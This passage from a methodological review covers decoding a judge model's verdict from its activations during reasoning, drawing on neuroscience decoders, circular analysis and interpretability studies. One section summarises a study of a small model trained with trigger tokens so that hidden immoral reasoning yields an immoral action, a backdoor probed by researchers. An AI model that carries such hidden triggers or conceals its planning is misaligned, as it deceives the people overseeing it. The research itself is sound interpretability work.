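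Running both a frozen probe and a refitted one can be informative. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares a frozen probe with one refitted at each checkpoint (a saved version of a model from some point in its training) and finds that their accuracies change differently late in training. If the refitted probe succeeds where the frozen one fails, the activations still contain predictive information, but not in the form that the frozen probe measures. In the two-axis example, that information was answer length, and identifying it required a length control.

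Jang and colleagues made a similar comparison for judges, across sources of answers and without a reasoning trace. When tested on another model's answers, a readout trained on the judge's own answers came within 0.009 AUROC of one trained on the other model's answers.

### Decoding decisions in monkeys

Neuroscientists have used fixed decoders to follow decisions in the brain. Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, recorded from electrodes in the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys watched a field of moving dots and then reached for a target to report whether the motion was to the left or right. A linear decoder, trained on earlier recordings, estimated the log odds of the two choices every 10 milliseconds from the preceding 50 to 100 milliseconds of activity. Its accuracy was near chance before the dots appeared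 and rose to 98% or 99% by the end of the longest presentations.

The decoder had to be ready in advance because the experiment used its output during the trial. When the readout reached a preset value, the computer removed the dots and the monkey had to choose at once, like a judge model forced to give its verdict. Across these trials, the decoder's actual accuracy differed from its predicted accuracy by only 1.7% in one monkey and 1.9% in the other. The readout could therefore be read as a probability during a decision, although the researchers stress that it is only a proxy for the brain's state.

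In another experiment, the computer stopped the trial when the readout changed sign and met preset criteria for size and stability. This detected 2,712 apparent changes of mind. They were more common early in the trial and when the motion was weak, and more of them corrected an error than caused one, as expected from earlier behavioural studies. Peixoto and colleagues had trained the decoder only on choices at the end of trials, with no information about changes of mind, so its training couldn't have produced these patterns. However, in one monkey the predictions were off by 9.3% on trials with a change of mind, so the same readout can mean something slightly different after a reversal.

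The researchers also tested how much accuracy they lost by not refitting the decoder. For each period of the trial, they compared one decoder with a series of decoders trained on successive 50-millisecond windows. The two methods were almost equally accurate while the dots were visible, but the refitted decoders did better during the reach because the activity that represented the choice was changing quickly. In the live experiments, Peixoto and colleagues had used separate decoders for the dots, the delay and the period after the signal to move, keeping each decoder fixed within its period. A study of judge models could do the same for the prompt, the reasoning and the verdict, but it would have to set the boundaries between them in advance.

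*Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* (2015) trained its decoder on trials where only one target was available, then applied it to trials where the monkey could choose freely. Most free choices looked rapid and steady, but in some trials the activity indicated first one target and then the other, and in others the monkey was slow to form a clear plan. The equivalent for a judge model would be to train the decoder on pairs where one answer is obviously worse, then apply it to close comparisons.

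### Choosing after looking

Fixing the decoder in advance also keeps researchers from choosing the version whose trajectories look best. Even with one linear decoder, they have to choose a layer, a direction, the steps and a threshold. If they make these choices after seeing the trajectories, the choices themselves can produce the pattern they report.

The classic warning comes from brain imaging. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) took scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. They used all the scans to select voxels, small volumes of tissue, from one brain region, keeping those whose activity differed between any two conditions. They split the data only after this selection, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the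 even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the category of the object and the task with over 90% accuracy.

The researchers then put random numbers through the same analysis and got equivalent results. The test data had helped to select the voxels, so the two halves of the data were no longer independent. When the researchers selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that finding was an artefact. Accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% but remained significant, so that finding was real but had been exaggerated.

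Kriegeskorte and colleagues call this double dipping, and found it in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They don't claim that the main conclusions of all 57 papers were wrong. Nested cross-validation avoids the problem, but picking the best layer on all the data and then cross-validating only the weights repeats the mistake in the voxel example.

Suppose a judge's activations contain nothing about the verdict, and a researcher tests probes on 100 traces, half ending in A. By chance, a probe's AUROC will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.06. The grid of activations described earlier has 2,160 cells. If their results were independent, the best would have an expected AUROC of about 0.70. Neighbouring activations are similar, which reduces the effect, but the best cell's AUROC will still overstate how well it predicts the verdict.

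*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measured the effect of choosing a layer by its test score, using real data and neural networks that analyse electrical recordings of the brain. Compared with choosing the layer by its score on separate validation data, this raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. It also reversed the comparison between the best layer and the output layer in 9 of 36 cases. If the output layer is among the candidates, the layer with the highest test score can never score below it, so it becomes almost unavoidable to claim that the middle layers hold more information.

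Picking a new best layer at each step is a milder form of refitting, and it can hide a decoder's failures. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook wording and tested them on other styles of medical writing. AUROC fell by 0.095 on average when the researchers chose the best layer for each style. It fell further when they chose one layer using textbook wording alone, which is the realistic case when the later text is unknown.

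Thresholds matter most for claims about timing. Suppose the readouts for a judge that finally chooses A are 0.3, 0.9, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0 at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the trace. The verdict appears at 20% with a threshold of 0.25, at 40% with 0.5, and at 80% with 1.0. If the readout also has to stay above the threshold, the result for 0.5 moves to 80%. A researcher who has seen the numbers could defend any of these choices.

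Defining a change of mind involves even more choices. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) decodes the choices of an artificial network on a task with moving dots. It uses the average readout when the dots start moving, 2.2, as the dividing line instead of zero. A change of mind counts only if the readout passes that line by a set margin and stays there for at least four time steps. The results were similar for most of the values the researchers tried. Reporting that check is good practice, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the finding depends on the margin.

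The choice of steps can go wrong in the same way. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites a study whose authors stated that they chose their time windows after inspecting the waveforms. The paper adds that the practice is rarely so explicit, because researchers can alternate between preliminary plots and tests for months until they forget which came first.

Sorting traces after seeing their readouts can even create an apparent shift. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment, and the low group's activity then seems to increase. If someone picks the traces with the lowest early readouts, many of those readouts will be low because of noise at that step. Later readouts from the same traces will be higher on average even if nothing has changed, and the plot will look as if the judge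 had shifted toward A.

A single setting can decide the main conclusion, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) illustrates. The researchers inserted a direction into a model's activations and compared how well a probe and the model's own answers located it. With the same insertion setting for both, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%, but the model reached 89.6% with a setting selected for its answers. The researchers disclose that they chose the main fixed setting after examining the full range, so readers know to treat that comparison as exploratory.

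None of this rules out a decoder that would also work on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish's brain scan, argues that probing and other techniques can give plausible results on randomly initialised networks. Jeon and colleagues found that, for half of their models, untrained copies matched or beat the trained network on sleep and emotion data, even when they chose the layer properly. Researchers studying a judge model can check for this by running the saved traces through an untrained copy and repeating the whole procedure on that copy.

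### A frozen probe on judges

Shaik and colleagues give the clearest example of freezing a decoder with judge models. They declared the four depths in advance, and their nested cross-validation on the 534 JudgeBench pairs produced five probes per judge for predicting flips, one for each held-out part. Together, the probes show how well the training method works, but they don't provide a single decoder that someone could apply elsewhere.

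The researchers used cross-validation on all 534 pairs to choose the layer and penalty. They then trained one probe per judge on the full set and froze each probe along with its standardisation. They applied the frozen probes to 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench without further training, threshold selection or recalibration.

| Judge | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | AUROC, MT-Bench | Brier score, probe | Brier score, constant |
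|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.504 | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.234 | 0.251 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.315 | 0.172 | 0.735 | 0.135 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.373 | 0.173 | 0.853 | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.403 | 0.192 | 0.734 | 0.150 | 0.200 |

The last column shows the score of a predictor that always outputs the JudgeBench flip rate, calculated from the two flip rates. The probes beat it for every judge, although flips were much rarer on MT-Bench. Always predicting the MT-Bench rate, which would not be known in advance, would be a harder baseline to beat. It would score 0.143 for Qwen3-8B, still much worse than the probe, but 0.235 for Qwen3-1.7B, almost as good as the probe. The probe for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, can rank comparisons to some extent, but its probabilities are hardly more useful than the average flip rate.

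Llama's AUROC was 0.621 on JudgeBench and 0.734 on MT-Bench. The two figures come from different probes and different comparisons, so the higher MT-Bench figure doesn't show that freezing improved the probe. The MT-Bench results also cover only 75% of the available comparisons, mainly because Llama often failed to follow the required format.

Shaik and colleagues also made some smaller decisions in advance. They would not report AUROC if a judge flipped on fewer than 5% or more than 95% of pairs, because either flipped or unflipped pairs would be too few. They picked 100 pairs for a repeat test by hashing the pair identifiers, so they could not choose convenient ones. Judging those pairs again in the same order changed no verdicts.

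The study shows how to freeze a decoder but does not follow a verdict through reasoning. It takes one reading just before the verdict, with the Qwen3 models' thinking mode off. A version that followed the reasoning would predict the final verdict instead of flips. Its declared plan would need to specify the reading points and the step used to train the probe, and it would need to apply the same probe at every step of each held-out trace. Training on the step just before the verdict would be convenient but risky, because the probe might only detect the written conclusion that *Cherry-pick Override* describes.

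### What to freeze, and on which data

Researchers can use training data to choose a layer without biasing the test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training set and takes the earliest one with the highest AUROC. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports results for layers specified in advance. It also shows why training scores can't replace a test, since one of its probes had an AUROC of 0.98 on the training data but 0.51 on new data.

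A dated record lets readers check such promises. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, used one. Before computing any held-out result for a model, the researchers committed a short document to git, a system that records every version of a file. The document fixed the data split, the layers, the method for finding the direction, and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark. They reported all the outcomes, including the failures.

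But with language models, even a dated plan offers less protection than it appears to. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model repeatedly and revise the analysis before registering it. The paper proposes registering a test on a model that doesn't exist yet. A decoder's weights generally won't work on a new judge, so researchers would have to register the training procedure and use it to produce new weights.

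For a study that follows a judge's verdict through its reasoning, the checklist could look like this:

| Freeze | Data that may inform the choice |
|---|---|
| Judge version, prompt, sampling settings and rule for unusable outputs | Pilot questions that the study then discards |
| Label, and the split into training, validation and test questions | None of the activations |
| Steps for training the decoder and steps for applying it | Pilot questions, before anyone plots a test trajectory |
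| Layer and penalty | Cross-validation within the training questions |
| Means and standard deviations, weights w and constant b | Training questions only |
| Threshold, and the margin and duration that count as a change of mind | Validation questions |
| Baselines, controls and the result that would count against the claim | Pilot, training and validation questions |
| Final analysis | Test questions, once, with every planned step and outcome in the report |

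## Does a decoder trained at one step work at another?

Using the same decoder at every step ensures that changes in the readout don't come from retraining the decoder. But the decoder works only at steps where the model represents the verdict in the form the decoder learned. A flat readout can therefore mean either that the judge has no verdict yet or that the decoder can't read the verdict at that step.

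### Rotation, shift and a change of text

One possible cause is that the direction separating the A cases from the B cases rotates as the reasoning proceeds. Even if the two groups stay equally far apart at every step, a fixed decoder then picks up only the part of the difference along its own direction, which is the full difference times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The table shows the effect for groups two standard deviations apart, with the same normally distributed noise in every direction.

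| Angle between the directions | Separation along the decoder | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
| 120° | −1.0 | 0.24 |
| 180° | −2.0 | 0.08 |

A refitted decoder would score 0.92 in every row. A decoder with an AUROC far below 0.5 must also be detecting the verdict, since it consistently ranks the cases backwards.

The average activation can also shift between steps, but only movement along the decoder's direction changes the scores. Suppose the decoder gives +1 for A and −1 for B at its training step, and every score is 1.5 higher at another step. The scores become 2.5 and 0.5, so with a threshold of zero the judge appears to favour A in every case. If half the verdicts are A, accuracy falls to 50% while the AUROC stays at 1.

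A change in the type of text can be a bigger problem. A judge may restate the question, work through each answer and then conclude. A decoder trained on the concluding sentences may rely on features of sentences like "the first answer is therefore right". Those features are absent while the judge is still subtracting 14:40 from 17:05, so moving the threshold doesn't help.

### A direction that changed sign

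In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) paired yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a logistic probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate the factual answers from the false ones. They then replayed conversations to the model and applied the same probe after each turn. The probe kept working on basic science questions, but on questions about the conversation's own topic, it came to rank the false answers above the factual ones. They did not use the model as a judge.

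In one of these conversations, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma answered 77.8% of the questions about chakras correctly without the conversation and none after it. The probe failed as a detector of facts, but the model's own answers had reversed too, so the probe may have been right about which answers the model now favoured. The same ambiguity would arise for a judge if its decoder was trained on reference labels and the judge changed its verdict.

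Lampinen and colleagues also replayed a scripted debate in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The readouts swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A judge that argues for A in one paragraph and for B in the next could plausibly produce similar swings without changing its verdict.

### Testing every decoder at every step

A full matrix of training and test steps can narrow down these explanations, which a single row of readouts can't separate. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes this method for recordings of brain activity and calls it temporal generalisation. Researchers train one decoder per step and test each decoder on held-out cases at every step, so 60 steps give 3,600 scores. Rows are training steps and columns are test steps. Each row shows how one fixed decoder performs across all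 steps, and the diagonal shows how decoders perform at the step they were trained on.

With only two steps there are four scores. The AUROCs below are invented to illustrate three patterns.

| Trained at | Tested at | Diagonal | Square | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early step | Early step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Early step | Late step | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Late step | Early step | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
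| Late step | Late step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

In a diagonal pattern, each decoder works only near its own step. The verdict can be predicted throughout, but the activation patterns that predict it keep changing. In an example from King and Dehaene, people heard four identical sounds followed by a fifth that was either the same or different. Decoders could detect the odd sound from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after it began, but each one worked only briefly.

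A square pattern means that one direction works at all the steps. The brain's later response to a rare melody showed this pattern. Refitting a decoder at each step would not have been enough to distinguish it from a diagonal pattern, because both patterns can have the same scores on the diagonal.

In a one-sided pattern, transfer between two steps is better one way than the other. One possible cause is a signal that grows along a constant direction. In King and Dehaene's simulation of such a signal, decoders trained on strong data and tested on weak data did better than the reverse. The invented scores show the opposite. They are based on a separation of one standard deviation early and three late, and on an early decoder whose direction is 45 degrees off because it learned from noisier data. The early decoder still scores 0.93 on the late cases because they are easy, while the more accurate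 late decoder scores only 0.76 on the early cases because they are hard. Comparing decoders on the same test step is therefore safer. The late decoder scores higher on both steps, 0.76 to 0.69 on the early one and 0.98 to 0.93 on the late one, as expected if the direction is constant and the late data are better for finding it.

Some matrices contain patches where the decoder performs below chance. King and Dehaene describe a decoder that learned the position of an image from brain activity when the image appeared, then systematically predicted the wrong position when it disappeared. They recommend AUROC over accuracy because a decoder applied away from its training time may put every case in one class, as in the shift example. But an AUROC matrix hides shifts completely, so a study of a judge should also report a matrix of accuracies.

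If two decoders trained at different steps each succeed at their own step and fail at the other's, that is the clearest sign that the failures come from using the wrong decoder. If one step had no verdict to read, the decoder trained there should be at chance even at that step. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* interprets the same pattern of successes and failures in brain recordings as evidence that different populations of neurons are active at the two times. Controls for features such as answer length are still necessary.

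*The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* adds that the noise must also be stable. This matters for logistic probes because their weights partly cancel noise. If the noise changes between steps, such a probe can fail even when the difference between A and B cases keeps the same direction. A difference-of-means probe doesn't depend on this cancellation, so it would be a useful comparison.

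*Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* summarises the matrix by comparing how long the average decoder keeps working with how long decoding succeeds along the diagonal. If a judge's verdict were decodable at 40 steps but the average decoder worked at only 10, one fixed decoder would typically cover a quarter of those steps. No one seems to have published such a matrix for a judge's reasoning, so the nearest evidence comes from other models.

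### Activations differ from step to step

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B as it solved school mathematics problems. They prompted it to start each part of its solution with a marker such as "Step 2:", saved the activation just before each marker, and trained linear classifiers to recognise the step number. The classifier for step 1 was over 99% accurate at every layer. Those for steps 3, 4 and 5 were nearly as accurate in the deeper layers of two of the model's three versions. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged 59%.

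If step numbers are this easy to read, the average activation must differ between steps. The verdict readout therefore probably shifts between steps too, but it might not, because the differences could be perpendicular to the verdict direction.

The activations also change much more between steps at the start of a solution than at the end. In the final layer, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two activations) averaged 0.72 between the first two steps of correct solutions and 0.19 between the last two. Activations one step earlier will therefore be more similar to those a decoder was trained on near the end than activations from the beginning will be. These distances compare whole activations, so they don't show how far a verdict direction rotates.

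Sun and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict whether the model's final answer would be correct, using the activation before the answer and the change since the last step. It reached an AUROC of 0.87, while features from the first two or three steps gave an average of only 0.61 to 0.63. The late decoder still scored about 0.85 after they balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions, so length was not the main reason for its high score.

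The decoder transferred poorly, however. The table compares it with the step-number classifiers, which also learned from the mathematics problems with the prescribed format.

| Test data | Correctness decoder, AUROC | Step-number classifiers, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.73 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 0.64 | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| School mathematics, free format | 0.60 | 0.83 to 0.93 |

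The free-format result is the most worrying for following a judge, because the questions came from the same dataset and the model still used "Step" headings unprompted in nearly two thirds of its solutions. Sun and colleagues conclude that correctness predictors need calibration for each domain. Calibration alone would not be enough, because an AUROC of 0.60 means the decoder ranks the cases badly, and moving a threshold cannot improve a ranking.

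Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to detect activations that lead a model to a correct direct answer, and these probes also weakened when the task changed. Probes trained on one of their 25 tasks scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings for both models. But for LLaMA, the mean AUROC fell from 0.84 on new questions from the training task to 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. Transfer to or from arithmetic was weaker still, at 0.55 to 0.63. A probe can therefore score above chance on a new task and still be too weak to follow individual cases.

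### When the state changes and not the decoder

A falling score can also be correct if the model has moved away from the state that the decoder detects. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, argues this for a small GPT-2 model that reasons in six successive vectors, called latent positions, instead of words. The model responds to social dilemmas by describing an action, so it is not a judge.

Ramjee trained the model with two artificial trigger tokens. Training examples with only the first trigger paired immoral reasoning with a moral action, while examples with both triggers paired it with an immoral action. The second trigger alone changed nothing. In tests, the model chose a moral action in 91.7% of cases with only the first trigger and in 12.4% with both.

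At each latent position, Ramjee trained a separate linear probe to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the second. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish runs with only the first trigger from runs with none, using 1,000 cases of each. Both kinds of test run nearly always end in a moral action, so a probe that merely predicted the action would fail.

| Latent position | First trigger, correctly detected | No trigger, correctly rejected |
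|---|---|---|
| 1 | 887 | 906 |
| 2 | 839 | 908 |
| 3 | 774 | 909 |
| 4 | 702 | 910 |
| 5 | 631 | 914 |
| 6 | 563 | 917 |

Ramjee attributes the decline to the model's state because the errors are one-sided. The probes' results on runs without a trigger stayed steady, whereas probes that had become worse should have made more mistakes there too. The activations also support this explanation, since runs with only the first trigger began closer to the runs with both triggers and ended closer to the runs with none. Ramjee describes this as planning followed by suppression.

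The argument works well against a uniform shift, since a shift large enough to lose 324 detections would normally have added more than 11 correct rejections. Rotation between positions can't explain the decline either, because each position has its own probe. But the triggered runs may still carry the information in a direction the probe never learned, because its training examples all included the second trigger. Training a new probe at position 6 on runs with only the first trigger and runs with none would test this.

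The size of the decline is also uncertain. The counts for position 6 give an accuracy of 74.0%, but the paper's main results give 58.3% for the same test. Accuracy still falls steadily in both sets of figures.

Counting errors separately for A and B would be useful for judges too. If a judge's activations shift towards A, the decoder gets more A cases right and more B cases wrong. If the verdict signal fades and the threshold stays midway between the groups, accuracy falls for both.

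### Reading the whole trace or only the answer

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, tested whether a decoder benefits from seeing activations from the whole trace. Their decoder, a hidden-state reward model (HSRM), is a small neural network with about two million parameters. It reads a problem-solving model's activations at the ends of reasoning steps and ranks eight of that model's solutions to the same problem. The decoder does the evaluating, so the model it reads is not a judge.

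Li and Zhu ran two Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where the model deliberates at length before writing an answer. They trained one version of the decoder on activations from both the deliberation and the answer, and another on activations from the answer alone. The scores below are AUROCs for ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones within each problem.

| Problem-solving model | Whole trace | Answer only |
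|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.669 | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.672 | 0.884 |

The version that read the whole trace had all the activations that the other version used, so its worse performance was not due to missing information. Li and Zhu suggest that during deliberation the model may temporarily represent a wrong hypothesis, or an error it is about to correct, so activations from that stage reflect the current reasoning more than the final result. Another possibility is that the decoder averages over its steps, and a long deliberation dilutes the signal from the few steps that matter.

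In a separate test without thinking mode, including earlier steps did not make the decoder worse. On school mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B's decoder scored 0.691 from the last activation and 0.714 from all the steps, a difference close to the variation between training runs. Adding activations from the same kind of text seems safe, but mixing activations from deliberation with those from a finished answer can make the decoder worse. The thinking-mode comparison covers only two models and one benchmark, and the choice of activations made little practical difference there. For the smaller model, the solution picked as the best of eight was correct 82.0% of the time with the whole trace and 83.7% with the answer alone. For the larger model, the figures were 86.3% and 87.0%.

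### Remedies and what they cost

Training on pooled steps gives the decoder examples from the whole trace, so it can learn a direction that works throughout if one exists. If the verdict lies along perpendicular directions at two steps, the best single direction is 45 degrees from each. For groups two standard deviations apart, that reduces the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.84 at both steps. If the direction reverses completely, the examples from the two steps cancel out and no single direction works for both. Pooling can also lead the decoder to rely on features that matter only early, as in the answer-length example.

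Pooling protects only against variation that was in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues trained their main probe on ordinary questions and on the same questions after an instruction to give the opposite of every answer. An earlier probe, trained without the opposite-answer examples, had reversed under that instruction. The main probe did not, but it still reversed in the conversations about consciousness and chakras.

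Centring subtracts the average activation at each step, which researchers calculate from the training questions:

s_t = w · (h_t − m_t) + b

In the shift example, centring turns 2.5 and 0.5 back into +1 and −1. It needs no verdict labels, but it doesn't correct for rotation, and it removes any leaning that all the cases share. If a judge initially favours whichever answer comes first, the average readout will be on the A side, and centring will make the judge look neutral. Also, when steps are defined as fractions of the trace's length, nobody knows which average to subtract until the judge has finished writing.

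Researchers can instead leave the readouts unchanged and choose a threshold for each step on separate validation questions. In the shift example, a threshold of 1.5 would restore perfect accuracy. Sun and colleagues did something similar when they compared each step of a solution with the average for correct solutions at that step. They set a limit for each step on held-out data and intervened when a solution exceeded it. This approach needs labels, and readouts from different steps no longer share a scale. A readout of 1.2 could count as A at one step and B at the next, so an apparent change of verdict might come from the threshold and not from the activations.

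Centring and separate thresholds both amount to refitting the constant b at every step while keeping the weights w fixed. This is a reasonable compromise if the matrix's off-diagonal AUROCs are high but its off-diagonal accuracies are poor. If the AUROCs are poor too, neither will help.

Forced verdicts provide a check that doesn't depend on any direction in the activations. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) forced a model solving mathematics problems to answer after each step of its reasoning. Accuracy was 14% after step 2, 27% after step 3 and 56% with the complete reasoning, and fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after step 1. These results would be a strong reason to doubt a probe that seemed to detect the finished answer at step 1. A judge's forced verdicts should be compared with its own final verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct.

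Combining this check with a decoder trained at the step in question helps to interpret a flat readout.

| Fixed decoder | New decoder trained at that step | Forced verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At chance | At chance | Unrelated to final verdict | No readable verdict yet |
| At chance | Above chance | Usually matches final verdict | A verdict in a form the fixed decoder misses |
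| At chance | Above chance | Unrelated to final verdict | A feature that predicts the verdict, such as answer length |
| High AUROC, low accuracy | Above chance | Usually matches final verdict | A shift in the average activation |

Forced verdicts require extra runs and can also be misleading. Boppana and colleagues found that the confidence of their probes on DeepSeek-R1 closely tracked the accuracy of its forced answers to multiple-choice questions. In smaller models from the same family, the probes improved as the reasoning went on, but the forced answers did not. The researchers suggest that the forced answers may be less accurate because the prompt interrupts the model with text it would not have written. A disagreement between a probe and a forced verdict therefore doesn't necessarily mean the probe is wrong.

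## What have decoders found inside models that judge?

There is little direct evidence on how a verdict forms during a judge's reasoning. No published study seems to train a decoder on a judge's final verdicts and then apply it unchanged throughout the reasoning, with a full set of controls. Most studies of judges read activations at a single token, and Shaik and colleagues claim only that such a reading predicts flips, not that the judge uses the information. The closest thing to a record of a decoder's readings over the course of a judge's reasoning comes from a five-day training project on invented criminal cases.

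### Guilty or innocent?

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz did the project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research, and described it on the forum LessWrong. They had Claude 4.5 Opus write 92 criminal cases, each with a defendant, a charge and an indictment that leaves room for doubt. In one case, police find 47 grams of cocaine in Steven Brooks's apartment, and the law presumes intent to sell for amounts above 28 grams. Brooks says he bought in bulk for a discount and uses 3 to 4 grams a day. The judge is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that reasons about the case and then answers "guilty" or "innocent".

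After every sentence of the reasoning, the researchers cut the trace, inserted "VERDICT:" and compared the logits of the two possible answers:

lean = logit("innocent") − logit("guilty")

A positive lean means the model would favour "innocent" if it had to answer at that point. Most cuts come before the model has written a conclusion, so the lean doesn't just repeat one, unlike the verdict token in *Cherry-pick Override*.

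The lean rose and fell as the model went through the evidence, rather than moving steadily towards the final verdict. It sometimes changed sign partway and could still shift substantially in the last few sentences. In the Brooks case, it jumped towards "guilty" after a sentence about the quantity and the paraphernalia, then returned to near neutral after the next sentence, which gave Brooks's explanation that the scale was for dieting and the bags were for food.

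JeaniceK and colleagues think these late shifts suggest genuine deliberation, at least in some cases, but they give only one example and don't count the reversals. The lean may instead follow the latest sentence so closely because the interruption makes the model give too much weight to whatever it has just written. In that case, the swings exaggerate how much its overall assessment changed.

The researchers then trained probes to predict the lean from the activations, without the inserted cue. They trained on the reasoning from 16 cases and applied the same probe to every sentence they tested in held-out cases, so this is a fixed decoder. It predicts the forced verdict at each sentence, not the final verdict. The score is the share of sentences where the probe's output has the same sign as the lean.

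An attention probe scored 95%, a small neural network 81% and a linear probe 72%. The neural network and the linear probe read activations averaged over tokens. Three other designs scored 50%, 33% and 24%. All six probes were trained on the last third of each trace, and each score comes from the best of three layers.

JeaniceK and colleagues suspect that the worst probes predict the same sign every time. If such a probe is right for 24% of sentences, always predicting the opposite sign would be right for 76%, which would beat the linear probe and come close to the neural network. The linear probe reached 85% in its best setting, when trained on whole traces, but only the attention probe was far above the implied 76% baseline.

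The attention probe still scored 85% when trained on only the last tenth of each trace. If the test sentences came from whole traces, as the description suggests, a decoder trained near the end of the reasoning also worked much earlier. This would be encouraging for fixed decoders, but the experiment is too small to be conclusive, and an attention probe may keep relying on the same early tokens.

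The probes did about as well on ambiguous cases as on clear ones. Of the 92 cases, 18 were ambiguous, meaning that ten runs of the judge produced between three and seven verdicts of each kind. On other kinds of judgment, the probes' results were mixed to poor. The project did not include a text-only baseline. Such a baseline might do well here because the judge's lean follows the evidence under discussion.

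The researchers also tested whether individual sentences in the reasoning affect the verdict. Using the 70B model of the same family, they took the 18 ambiguous cases, replaced one sentence at a time with an alternative from the model, let it continue, and checked the new verdict. Some replacements moved the results by 40 to 100 percentage points, while others had little effect. The influential sentences mostly recalled facts of the case. The reasoning does help to produce the verdict in these cases, but the effect is probably weaker in ordinary ones, because the researchers selected cases whose verdicts varied from run to run.

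### A verifier between paragraphs

In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come close to following a judge with a fixed decoder, although this was not their aim. They study verifiers, which are judge models that check a worked mathematics solution and name the first wrong step. A verifier typically writes one paragraph about each step, with a blank line between paragraphs. Some paragraphs seemed to repeat the solution's claims without checking them, so the researchers suspected that the verifier was already inclined to accept or reject a step before it began writing about it.

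To find this inclination in the activations, they took 500 flawed solutions and ran the verifier 16 times on each. They kept the solutions where at least one run found the error and at least one run declared everything correct. They then computed a difference-of-means direction at the blank line before the paragraph about the wrong step:

d = mean(h | the paragraph rejects the step) − mean(h | the paragraph accepts it)

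Comparing runs on the same solutions reduces the risk that the direction merely separates easy errors from hard ones, but the runs can still differ in their earlier text. When the model finds the error, it may already have been checking more carefully for several paragraphs, and the direction could partly represent that more careful checking.

When the researchers added this direction at every blank line, Qwen3-8B missed up to 33.3% fewer errors in one set of mathematics problems. Adding a similar direction for leniency removed up to 56.5% of false rejections. The activations at the blank lines can therefore influence what the verifier writes next.

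The full method also includes a readout, the cosine similarity between the current activation and the fixed direction, which it computes at each blank line. It changes the activation only if the similarity is below a set limit. Zhou and colleagues use these similarities to decide when to intervene and don't report how they change over a trace. Recording them on runs without intervention would give a curve for each verifier trace, with one value per paragraph, which could be tested against the paragraph's eventual acceptance or rejection.

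### Separating the judgment from the answer format

The other studies of judges read activations before any reasoning trace exists, or don't follow the trace as it develops. Their results are still useful for following a verdict because they show what a decoder trained close to the verdict may pick up.

Jang and colleagues asked language models whether a proposed answer was correct and had them reply immediately. A model that considers the answer correct should say "Yes" to "Is the proposed answer correct?" and "No" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" A decoder trained only on the first question can therefore detect that the model is about to say "Yes" instead of detecting that it judges the answer correct.

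The researchers trained their main readout on benchmark labels. The label-free part of their method is a correction to it. They give the model the same question and answer under two different instructions and subtract one activation from the other. The material under evaluation stays the same, so most of the difference should come from the instruction. After centring these differences, they find the directions along which they vary most from input to input. These directions form the expression subspace. If the columns of E are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, the corrected readout direction is

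w′ = w − E Eᵀ w

Suppose the first number of an activation represents the judgment, the second represents the coming word, and the readout direction is (0.6, 0.8).

| Model's judgment | Question | Activation | Original readout | Corrected readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Is it correct?" | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Incorrect | "Is it correct?" | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Correct | "Is it incorrect?" | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.6 |
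| Incorrect | "Is it incorrect?" | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.6 |

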